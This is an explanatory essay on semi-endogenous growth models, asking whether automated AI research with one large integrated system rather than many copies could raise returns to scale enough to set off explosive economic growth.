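# One larger AI system or many copies: whether automated research could have higher returns to scale and set off explosive growth

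## The growth model and what it predicts for automated research

Economists attribute most long-run growth in living standards to better technology, and better technology to research. So far people have done that research, with machines to help them. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do it without them, the supply of research would depend on how many computers an economy can build rather than how many scientists it can train. Some economists have asked whether growth would then keep accelerating. The answer depends largely on how much faster technology advances when research effort grows, which may depend on the form that effort takes. One large, well-connected AI system might or might not achieve more than many separate copies using the same total computing power. The arguments on both sides use the same small model of growth, whose predictions depend mostly on two parameters.

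### From researchers to growth

GDP per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year for the past 150 years (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Jones's explanation starts from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 argument that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person, and that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ideas.

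The idea production function puts this into a formula:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, measured so that a 1% increase lets each worker produce 1% more. Its growth rate, g_A, is the rate of technological progress. L is the number of researchers. In the simplest version, researchers are a fixed share of the population, so L is also proportional to the population and the workforce. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

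The exponent λ measures the returns to scale in research. If research input rises by 1% and the level of technology is held fixed, progress speeds up by λ%. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5. Jones interprets a λ below 1 as duplication, since two laboratories may pursue the same discovery. A λ below 1 can also reflect the difficulty of dividing research into tasks that people can do at the same time.

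The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If technology is 1% more advanced and research input has not changed, progress is β% slower. With β = 1, a doubling of technology halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve it further. (Some authors, Jones among them in other work, write the equation for the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate. They then use an exponent φ, which equals 1 − β. A β of 3 is a φ of −2.)

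The long-run growth rate follows in two lines. Suppose g_A has settled at a constant value. Then the right-hand side of the formula must be constant too, so the drag from harder ideas has to cancel the push from added researchers exactly. The drag grows at β · g_A a year and the push at λ · g_L, where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Setting them equal gives

g_A = g_L · λ/β

The economy also tends towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers grows, and progress slows. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers grows quickly enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, and progress speeds up.

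If the number of researchers stops growing (g_L = 0), the long-run growth rate is zero, although technology never stops improving. Suppose technology is advancing by 1% a year when this happens, with λ = 1 and β = 3, values that fit the American record, as shown below. The rate of progress falls to 0.5% a year after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. By then technology is about 1.6 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 2.7 times under steady 1% growth.

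Earlier growth models lacked this feature. In Romer's original model and several that followed it, β is in effect zero, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate, and adding researchers permanently raises that rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this "scale effect", and he modified Romer's model to remove it. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on things the model takes as given, above all population growth.

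In Jones's accounting, population growth contributed only around 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of people in research. These can raise growth for decades but not indefinitely, so growth in the very long run depends on a rising head count. A country can double the share of its people in research from 1% to 2%, but it can't keep doubling it. Schooling makes each generation more productive than unschooled workers, but not more productive than the previous generation if both spent the same number of years at school.

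### The estimate of one third

All this depends on β being above zero, which can be tested. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis that β = 0. If it held, productivity growth and research effort should move together. They compared the two for the whole US economy from the 1930s on, and for particular industries, products and firms, including computer chips, several crops, and treatments for cancer and heart disease.

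In the economy as a whole, research effort multiplied over the decades while growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, stayed flat or declined. Each unit of research effort therefore produced a smaller and smaller proportional improvement in productivity. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern nearly everywhere they looked.

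The steady-state condition is enough to estimate λ/β. If the rate of progress is roughly constant while research effort grows, then β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the US economy, research effort has grown about three times as fast as technology, so λ/β is about 1/3. Jones gives an equivalent result, that the aggregate data are roughly consistent with β ≈ 3 if λ = 1.

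The shortcut somewhat overestimates the ratio where productivity growth has declined, because the added researchers did not keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The average also covers a wide range. With λ again set to 1, Jones reports values of β from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The aggregate figure is the natural starting point for growth in the whole economy, but it is an average over a particular mix of industries, and that mix could change.

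A limitation that matters more for what follows is that the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. An economy with λ = 1 and β = 3 produces the same long-run record as one with λ = 1/3 and β = 1, or with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. In the first, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, but problems get harder very fast. In the last, problems get harder slowly, but adding researchers barely helps. Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) points out that the estimate cannot distinguish a world where both parameters are very low from one where both are very high. As long as people do the research, the difference doesn't affect long-run growth, which depends only on the ratio.

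### Capital in place of researchers

Automating research in this model requires distinguishing between gross complements and gross substitutes. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative prices change. When it is below one, capital and labour are gross complements, and the scarcer input is a bottleneck. For example, a haulage firm that keeps buying lorries without hiring drivers soon stops carrying more freight. When the elasticity is above one, they are gross substitutes, and adding capital keeps raising output even if labour is fixed, because machines can take over what workers did. In today's economy the measured elasticity is at or below one.

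Trammell and Korinek's thought experiment changes this in one place only. AI makes capital a gross substitute for labour in research, while everywhere else (on farms, in factories, in hospitals) people remain the bottleneck. Because they do, output is still roughly proportional to A · L, technology times labour. Capital comes out of saved output, so the capital stock K grows in step with output and is proportional to A · L as well. Now put K where the researchers were:

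g_A ∝ A^(−β) · K^λ ∝ A^(−β) · (A · L)^λ = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

Technology now enters the formula in two ways. If it becomes 1% more advanced, the next improvement is harder to find, which slows progress by β%, as before. But output also rises by 1%, and in time so does the stock of machines that do research, which speeds up progress by λ%. This second effect was absent with human researchers, because better technology made them richer without making more of them. Whether automated research can sustain itself depends on which effect is larger.

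If the population is constant and λ is below β, the drag is the stronger effect, so each advance takes longer to arrive than the last and growth slows towards zero.

If λ equals β, the effects cancel, and technology grows at a constant exponential rate for as long as the conditions last, even with no new people. This is a knife-edge case, and there is no particular reason to expect two unrelated parameters to be exactly equal.

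If λ is above β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and growth is explosive in the strict sense, also called hyperbolic: the growth rate itself keeps rising with the level of technology. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.5. Every doubling of technology then raises the growth rate by 41%, so each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes about seven, the third five, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 34 years. On that date technology in the model is infinite. No real economy could follow it there, and what the result means in practice is that something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. (Some writers use "explosive growth" more loosely, for growth ten times faster than today's. An economy could have that without hyperbolic growth, and an economy on a hyperbolic path could take centuries to reach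 it if it started slowly enough.)

The test is therefore whether λ/β is above 1, and the estimate from the American record is 1/3. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a 1% advance brings in enough new capital to speed research up by 1%, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which slows research by 3%. The net slowdown is 2%, compared with 3% without automation. In the earlier example of a constant population and 1% initial growth, progress would still slow, but it would take 50 years to halve instead of 33. On this estimate, automating research alone does not sustain exponential growth with a constant population, let alone explosive growth.

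With a growing population there is a steady state again, and the same cancelling argument finds it. The drag is now (β − λ) · g_A and the push is λ · g_L as before, so

g_A = g_L · λ/(β − λ)

At a ratio of 1/3 this comes to g_L/2, compared with g_L/3 for human research. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by half a per cent a year instead of a third of a per cent. A 50% increase in the growth rate would be a historic achievement for any economic policy, but it is nowhere near a transformation. As λ approaches β, however, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the long-run growth rate rises without bound, so an economy could fall short of the explosive threshold and still grow many times faster than before.

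Everything here assumes that machines face the same λ as people did, an assumption that Trammell and Korinek themselves give reasons to doubt.

### The burst before the fade

Growth could change a lot before it reaches the steady state. When AI systems first become able to do research, only a small part of the economy's capital will be doing it. That part can grow much faster than the economy for a while because people move capital into it, just as the share of workers in research rose over the twentieth century.

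Trammell and Korinek take Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second, and they suppose that AI software is as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of that stock has doubled about every ten months for six years, and another five years at the same pace would multiply it by 64. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so it has room to rise before the economy runs short of people to build the chips. The figure of 10 million is rough, and the assumption about software is a bigger one than the estimate for the brain. If the brain needs ten times as many computations as Carlsmith estimated, the 10 million becomes 1 million, which is a delay of less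 than three years at the recent pace of growth.

The size and length of the burst depend on λ and β separately. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research input by ten in an economy with constant population and technology growing by 1% a year, and that research capital then grows only in step with output. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology growth jumps to 10% a year and falls to half that rate after five years. With λ = 1/3 and β = 1, it jumps to only about 2.2% a year but takes about 70 years to halve. In both cases technology ends up about 3.2 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump in research input. The American record fits both cases equally well, so it can't be used to tell whether automation would bring a short boom or a long, mild improvement. In practice, research input would probably rise over years, which would spread out the acceleration.

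The rapid growth might also not fade. The model holds the rest of the economy fixed while research accelerates, and people remain the bottleneck in production. But research could produce machines that can replace people in all production tasks, and Trammell and Korinek think a burst of automated research would bring those machines closer. If they came before the burst ended, capital could produce more capital without being limited by labour, and the rapid growth that was temporary under automated research alone could become permanent.

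## The argument for larger systems, cause by cause

Whether machines would face the same returns to scale as people depends on why adding researchers brings diminishing returns in the first place. Trammell and Korinek make their case that machines might do better in only four sentences and a footnote. With the implicit steps written out, it runs like this:

1. As long as people do the research, extra research input comes in the form of extra brains, and each brain exchanges information with the others only slowly.
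2. This slow exchange is one reason why progress speeds up less than in proportion to the number of researchers.
3. Computing capital doesn't have to come in separate units of a fixed size. A larger investment can pay for a larger integrated system, meaning a body of computing capital that works as one system, with fast internal communication and shared memory.
4. In a system like this, returns diminish more slowly than they do among people, or even increase.
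5. Whoever pays for automated research will build the larger system if it achieves more.

So λ may be higher when capital does the research than when people do.

Trammell and Korinek don't defend the claim that slow communication holds human research back, or say how much of the shortfall it explains, although the rest of the argument depends on this claim. They argue by analogy that anyone who assumed each new person needed a separate farm, and could never join others in a laboratory or a city, would underestimate what a larger population can achieve. The footnote adds that progress in AI owed a lot to the discovery, in 2009, that graphics processors could do more of the necessary computation in parallel, and to ever larger chips that let more computations run side by side with little delay. This shows that tightly connected hardware has been good for training AI models. It is weaker evidence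 about research, because nobody knows how to divide up a research programme the way engineers divide the arithmetic of a training run.

The argument also requires the advantage of integration to keep growing as the system grows. A large but constant advantage would not raise λ, because λ measures a proportional response. If fast communication made every automated researcher worth ten human ones and λ were 0.5, progress would be about three times as fast at any given scale, but doubling the number of researchers would speed it up by the same percentage as before.

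### Where the idea comes from

For the claim about larger systems, Trammell and Korinek cite Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which is about minds rather than economies. It surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one, whether that mind is an AI built from scratch or an upload (a software copy of a human brain).

Sotala observes that computers have gained power mostly by doing more operations in parallel. Extra processors may not let a mind think faster if its tasks don't divide well, but they could give it something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once and consider more factors in a decision. He cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. The correlations fit the idea that size helps, but they don't show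 how much extra research a given increase in size would produce, which an estimate of λ requires.

The other part of his case is communication. People can only listen or read so fast, and they misunderstand each other because they use the same word for different concepts. Digital minds could transmit far more at once, and could even connect to each other directly. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests that artificial links between two or more brains might only improve communication or, at the other extreme, merge them into a single mind, like a split-brain operation in reverse. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, an earlier post to the Extropy mailing list, argues that brains process information well partly because their parts share it at high bandwidth, so uploads that want to compete have a reason to share information as fast as they can. If that is right, larger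 investments would go into integrated systems, as step 5 assumes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how signal speed limits the size of brains and computers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, compared with 300 million metres a second for light. If a signal must make a round trip between any two parts of a system in under 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can't be larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet within the same limit. Signal delay therefore doesn't stop a computer from working as one unit on a scale far beyond any brain, though a system of that size might not make good use of its parts.

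Sotala also reports an objection from James Bach, who argued in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would make organisations more powerful without changing what kind of thing they are. Sotala replies that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them can take over their goals. The reply is reasonable, but it isn't specifically about size. Many of the advantages in Sotala's survey, such as sharing goals and passing skills between copies, apply just as much to a large number of small systems. Sotala also warns that most of the advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which he doesn't take for granted.

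### Number against size

A small model, which none of these authors uses, shows what the argument needs. Suppose a laboratory has a computing budget C and spends it on systems of size s, so it can afford C/s of them. Let R be the rate of progress they achieve at a given level of technology:

R = (C/s)^a · s^γ

The exponent a measures the returns to number. If system size stays the same, 1% more systems raise R by a%. The exponent γ measures the returns to size. If the number of systems stays the same and each is 1% larger, R rises by γ%. Collecting the terms in s gives

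R = C^a · s^(γ−a)

For a given budget, larger systems therefore help if γ is greater than a. The laboratory should then put its whole budget into one system (s = C), so R = C^γ and λ = γ. If γ is smaller than a, the laboratory should use the smallest systems that can do research and buy more copies as its budget grows, so λ = a.

For example, suppose a = 0.5, γ = 0.8, and the smallest useful system costs one unit. With a budget of 100 units, a hundred small copies achieve 10 times as much as one copy, ten systems of size ten achieve 20 times as much, and a single system of size 100 achieves 40 times as much. Doubling the budget raises progress by 74% if it goes into one larger system and by 41% if it goes into more copies. If γ were 0.3, the single large system would achieve only 4 times as much as the smallest one, so the hundred copies would be the better choice.

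When people do the research, s is fixed at one brain, so λ equals a, whatever the value of γ. With AI, a laboratory can choose between a larger system and more copies, and having that choice can't make things worse, because the laboratory can always use copies. This is probably why the argument seems plausible, but it assumes that a is at least as high for copies of an AI system as it is for people, which might not be true if the copies all think alike.

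The choice is all-or-nothing in the model because the exponents are constant, but real systems would be less uniform. For example, if γ fell below a once systems passed a certain size, a laboratory would build systems of that size and then copy them, which brings λ back to a. The distinction between one system and several is also less clear than the model implies. Two copies that exchange written messages are clearly separate, but if the link between them were as fast as the links inside them, they would in effect be one system of twice the size. Many arrangements are possible in between, and Sotala and Valpola describe a range from better communication to complete merger.

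Whether γ is likely to exceed a depends on why a is below 1 among human researchers and which of those causes an integrated system would remove.

### Duplicated work and slow communication

A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as much by doing the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output, because a second copy of the same blueprint adds no value, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More research input helps only if researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

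How much work researchers duplicate depends on what they know about each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising leads and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have chosen. On average, a hundred researchers would cover 63 of the leads and two hundred would cover 87, so doubling their number raises coverage by only 37%. If they instead kept a shared list and always took the next free lead, coverage would grow in proportion to their number until the first hundred had covered all 100 leads, and the second hundred would add nothing.

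Copies of an AI system could easily keep this kind of list. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Without such sharing, copying could make duplication worse, because a hundred identical copies with the same information might all pick the same lead. With it, they avoid duplicating work out of ignorance, and it's hard to see what a more integrated system would add. Neither copying nor integration creates more good leads once the existing ones run out. And even if the AI systems inside each company worked together perfectly, rival companies could still keep secrets and run the same experiments.

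Slow communication can hold back researchers even when they know exactly who is doing what. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so as a group grows, its members soon lose touch with most of what the others know. Organisations deal with this through managers, meetings and written reports, each of which leaves something out.

Copying avoids some of the inefficiency of large human groups. Trammell notes that new instances of an AI model can start with the same weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and the same context as the existing ones. They can share code and experimental records without years of education or an induction period. They should also misunderstand each other less, since they associate the same words with the same concepts. Incentives, as well as limited bandwidth, make large human groups inefficient. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's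 argument that members of a large group have an incentive to leave the work to others, because each person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result. Copies that share a goal don't have this incentive.

Copies can still pass only a limited amount of information to each other. If each copy can take in only so much at a time, a discovery made by one of a million copies reaches the others as a summary, and somebody has to decide what to include. An integrated system would differ most from a group of copies in this respect, because its parts could use each other's intermediate results without first turning them into messages. Of the causes that keep λ below 1 for people, slow communication is the only one that integration clearly addresses and copying leaves largely in place.

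However, communication within large systems also takes resources. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that communication already uses four fifths of the human cortex's energy, and that keeping neurons connected becomes harder as brains grow. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told the magazine he thinks diminishing returns to adding brain cells are very likely. Chips have different limits from neurons, but designers still have to spend money, space and energy on the links between chips. How far integration would raise λ depends on how these requirements grow with system size and on how much of the human shortfall comes from slow communication. The American growth record can't settle the second point, since it doesn't even determine λ.

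### Falling average talent

Adding researchers might also achieve less than expected because the new ones are not as good. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated how much this has mattered in the United States. By their count, the number of American researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and researchers' share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most talented people were already doing research in 1960, the newcomers would have lowered the average talent.

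No statistics measure research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they would gain from college, how good they would be at research, and how good they would be at other graduate jobs. Each person chooses the path with the highest return, which includes both pay and how attractive the work is. Ekerdt and Wu then looked for the distribution of abilities that best reproduced people's actual earnings and job choices.

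Earnings among researchers and other graduates became more unequal as college education expanded, as one would expect if the additional graduates were less able than those who would have gone to college anyway. A survey that followed the same graduates over several years also showed that people who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had been earning more than the colleagues they left. Ekerdt and Wu conclude that someone on the edge of a research career tends to be less able than the typical researcher.

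The average ability of American researchers fell by an estimated 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which slightly raised the average.

This raises the estimate of λ/β because research input grew less than the number of researchers. Six times as many researchers with about half the average ability provide only about three times the input. Since a smaller increase in input produced the same technological progress, research must respond more strongly to input. The correction makes the long-run growth rate in a broad class of models 1.85 times as high. Trammell and Korinek put the resulting λ/β at about 3/5, roughly 1.85 times Bloom and colleagues' 1/3.

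Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for the quality of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates. Ekerdt and Wu show that this isn't enough, because average pay falls when average ability falls, so the division gives something close to a head count.

The choice of data matters nearly as much as the correction. With ability held constant, Ekerdt and Wu's own count of researchers implies a β of 1.8 if λ = 1, which gives a ratio of 0.56 instead of 1/3. A correction of about the same size would bring this ratio close to 1, where automated research starts to sustain itself. This rough calculation combines separate results from their paper, but it suggests that 3/5 is not an upper bound.

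Duplication and poor communication get worse as the number of researchers grows, but average talent falls only while researchers' share of the workforce grows. This is because a larger population with the same share in research has proportionally more researchers at every level of ability. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the effect of falling talent transitional, whereas a λ below 1 is permanent.

Copying AI systems removes this effect completely, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. This is why Trammell and Korinek discuss the effect under the heading "Copies of Einstein". The copies don't need to be integrated into a larger system. If 3/5 is the right ratio for automated research, it already applies to copies of a fixed size, and any gain from larger systems would be additional.

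The 49% estimate depends on the assumption that the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates came from changes in who went to college and into research. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that inequality may also have risen for other reasons. They compare their model with an earlier study by Carneiro and Lee, who estimated that graduates' wage advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%.

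In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't rely on pay. They grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted how often later patents cited their work. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, with a steady decline in between. They also compared two generations of young Americans on a military aptitude test. Among those who became scientists or engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the younger generation, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

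### Specialised knowledge and sequential steps

Ekerdt and Wu themselves raise another possible explanation for the patent results. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones argued that the "burden of knowledge" grows as science advances, because researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, so they start later or specialise more narrowly. Later inventors might then get less out of their early years even if they are just as able.

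Most of this burden belongs in β because it comes from the level of technology, but it also affects λ. If every researcher knows only a small part of a field, a hundred of them must combine what they know to work on a broad problem, which brings back the communication overhead.

Sotala points out that it takes two to three decades to raise and educate a productive worker, while a trained AI can be copied in the time it takes to copy a file. If skills can be stored as separate modules, one mind could also learn a skill and pass it to all the others. Bostrom adds that the minds would need to store their knowledge in a common format, which copies of one model would have but unrelated systems might not.

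According to Bostrom, human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information. An AI model may likewise have learned every subject and still be able to attend to only a limited amount of material at once. Copying the model removes the need for training, but a second copy doesn't increase the first one's limit. A larger system with shared memory might, which could help to bring distant specialities together in one line of thought. Trammell and Korinek treat the possibility that large models would find new combinations of ideas as a separate argument, about a lower β.

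Steps that must wait for earlier ones are the hardest cause to remove. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more computers allow more runs at the same time without making any single run shorter.

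Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, to describe this limit. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, then n processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f = 0.95, ten processors are about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred are about 17 times as fast, and adding more can never make the speedup greater than 20 times. If research followed this formula, λ would not be constant. Adding 1% more processors would increase speed by about 0.66% at ten processors, but by only about 0.16% at a hundred.

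The formula applies equally to processors inside a large system and to separate copies, so integration doesn't get around it. A well-integrated system would save the time that researchers spend waiting for each other's messages, but not the time they spend waiting for an experiment. Faster processors would shorten the thinking and computing steps, but a small system with fast processors would have the same advantage. Sotala mentions a more hopeful result by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who noted that the parallel part of a problem is usually the part that grows as people add data. Extra processors may then solve a larger problem in the same time, even if they can't solve the original one any sooner. For research, this could mean testing a hundred designs in each round instead of ten, which is a real gain, although the number of rounds stays the same.

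### Copies that think alike

Copying a model solves some of the problems of human research. But copies have the same blind spots as well as the same strengths, a problem that may be less severe among human researchers.

In an online debate about how to model automated research, one participant compared hiring n more engineers with making n copies of a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would at first bring no ideas, training or background that Ava lacked, but the participant argued that they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as other engineers do. Hiring, by contrast, draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new engineer is likely to be a little worse than the last. On this view, n copies should be worth about n times as much as one.

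A critic in the same debate accepted this for the first few copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench all her biases, and that scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement rather than from a lone genius. The critic also pointed out that AI models need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy. The reply was that this comparison concerns a single task, whereas copies of a researcher would work on different tasks at the same time.

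Neither side had data, and they may both be right about different kinds of work. Shared biases do little harm when a laboratory has already decided which experiments to run and only needs someone to run them. They matter much more for judgements, such as which lead is worth following or whether a surprising result is real. Suppose n researchers each make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ. Averaging their judgements is then worth as much as averaging

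1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred researchers are worth about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million are worth less than two. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the shared part of the errors in place of the sequential part of the work. In terms of the model of number and size, correlated judgement lowers a for copies of an AI system, possibly below its value for people.

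Trammell accepts that this is a severe limitation at present. He writes that even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects the problem to be temporary, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains. Developers could train different instances on different material, or let them keep learning from different experiences, and Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually become more varied in their thinking than human teams of the same size. He doesn't say how much the extra training would cost or how varied the results would be if all the instances started from the same model.

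Building one large system instead wouldn't avoid the objection. It too would have a single set of habits from its training, and the fast internal communication that makes it useful could also spread an early mistake to all its parts before any part produced a conflicting result. A laboratory that wanted independent judgements might have to keep some of its systems apart, even if merging them would make better use of the hardware.

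Making copies more varied also has a drawback. Sotala expects copies to understand each other easily because they have such similar concepts, and they are likely to lose more of this advantage as their training diverges. A team might benefit from very different members when choosing what to investigate, and from nearly identical ones when it has thousands of experiments to run and compare.

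## How far returns to scale would have to rise

In the growth model, automated research sustains itself only if λ is greater than β. If the human λ/β is 1/3 and automation doesn't change β, automation has to more than triple λ. If the ratio is 3/5, which Trammell and Korinek take from Ekerdt and Wu's correction for falling talent, automation has to raise λ by more than two thirds. None of the reasons for expecting integrated systems to raise λ includes an estimate of how much.

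Whether tripling λ is a demanding requirement depends on its starting value, but the growth record determines only the ratio, not λ itself. For four possible values of human λ, the table shows the λ that automated research would have to exceed and how much doubling research capital would speed up progress at that λ.

| Human λ | Threshold if λ/β is 1/3 | Effect of doubling capital | Threshold if λ/β is 3/5 | Effect of doubling capital |
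|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 0.42 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3 | 8 times | 1.67 | 3.2 times |

If human λ is 0.25, an automated λ just above 0.75 is enough. Returns to research could still diminish, but less steeply than they do for people. If human λ is 1, automated research needs a λ above 3, so doubling the capital would have to make progress more than eight times as fast. It's hard to think of a mechanism that would do this at one scale, let alone at every scale.

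The case for larger systems is therefore strongest if people are bad at doing research together. If automation can at best divide labour perfectly, λ can approach 1 but not exceed it. β then has to be below 1, which requires a human λ below 1/3 on the first estimate and below 3/5 on the second. If human λ is higher than that, the argument works only with increasing returns, where a system twice as large does more than twice as much research. Trammell and Korinek allow for increasing returns but don't estimate them.

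Estimating λ separately requires varying the amount of research while holding the level of technology constant. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The groups all start from the same technology, so differences between them reflect λ more than β. But this would measure λ only for AI agents on one kind of problem, and the table also depends on the human λ.

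A rise in λ that stops short of the threshold could still speed up growth a great deal. With β = 1 and a population that grows by 1% a year, raising λ from 1/3 to 2/3 lifts long-run technology growth under automated research from 0.5% to 2% a year. A λ of 0.8 gives 4%, and 0.9 gives 9%.

### One-time gains and lasting ones

Automation could also make research much faster without bringing the economy any closer to the threshold. Suppose automated researchers do m times as much as people would with the same amount of research input, whatever that amount is. With a constant population,

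g_A ∝ m · A^(λ−β)

The factor m multiplies the growth rate, but the exponent on A is the same as before.

For example, take λ = 1/3 and β = 1, with technology growing by 1% a year, and let m be 10. Growth jumps to 10%, then falls to half that after 15 years. After a century it is 1.3% a year, compared with 0.6% without the jump. Technology is by then about ten times as advanced as it would have been, which would make the world much richer, but growth would still be slowing.

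Many of AI systems' advantages could be of this kind. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, but adds that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling". Comparing one automated laboratory with one human laboratory can't separate the two kinds of gain. Separating them would require at least two automated laboratories of different sizes, to see whether the larger one has a proportionally bigger lead over people.

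The model of number and size from the previous section makes the same distinction. There progress is (C/s)^a · s^γ, with a for the returns to number and γ for the returns to size, and a laboratory puts its whole budget C into one system if γ is greater than a. Suppose instead that the size s of the largest system engineers can build grows as C^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. Substituting this for s gives

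λ = a + κ(γ − a)

When κ = 0, the largest feasible system stays the same size, so a bigger budget only buys more copies and λ equals a. When κ = 1, a single system can use any budget, and λ equals γ. λ is above β only if κ is greater than (β − a)/(γ − a).

With a = 1/3, β = 1 and γ = 1.2, κ must exceed about 0.77. A γ of 1.2 means that a system twice as large does 2.3 times as much research, and a κ of 0.77 means that when the budget grows tenfold, the largest feasible system becomes almost six times as large. The threshold for κ falls to 0.57 if γ is 1.5, and to 0.4 if γ is 2. If γ stays at 1.2 but a is 3/5, as Ekerdt and Wu's correction would suggest for equally able copies, the threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.67.

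If γ is at or below β, however, no κ is high enough, because even a laboratory that could build systems of any size would have a λ no higher than β. The argument therefore needs larger systems to be better than copies and, with β = 1, to have increasing returns as well.

In this model too, a single breakthrough in connecting chips gives a one-time gain. If it made the largest feasible system a thousand times as large, progress would be about 400 times as fast at γ = 1.2. But if the size limit then stayed fixed, λ would return to 1/3 for every later increase in the budget.

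### How soon growth would explode

Above the threshold, the date of the explosion depends on how far λ exceeds β and how fast technology is already growing. Write ε for λ − β and g_0 for the growth rate when automated research begins, and keep the population constant. If technology becomes 1% more advanced, its growth rate rises by ε%. At a growth rate of g, this means that g increases by ε · g² a year, so 1/g falls by ε every year. It starts at 1/g_0 and reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

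T = 1/(ε · g_0) years

With ε = 0.25 and g_0 = 10%, 1/g starts at 10 and falls by 0.25 a year, so it reaches zero after 40 years. Growth reaches 20% a year after 20 years, 40% after 30 and 100% after 36. If technology starts out growing by only 2% a year, the same ε means 1/g takes 200 years to reach zero, and growth is still only 4% after the first 100. An economy could therefore be well over the threshold for a generation before anyone noticed.

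One-time gains do matter here. If automation multiplies g_0 by ten, the explosion comes in a tenth of the time. So although the exponent determines whether growth explodes, a large enough initial jump could bring the explosion within the lifetimes of people alive today.

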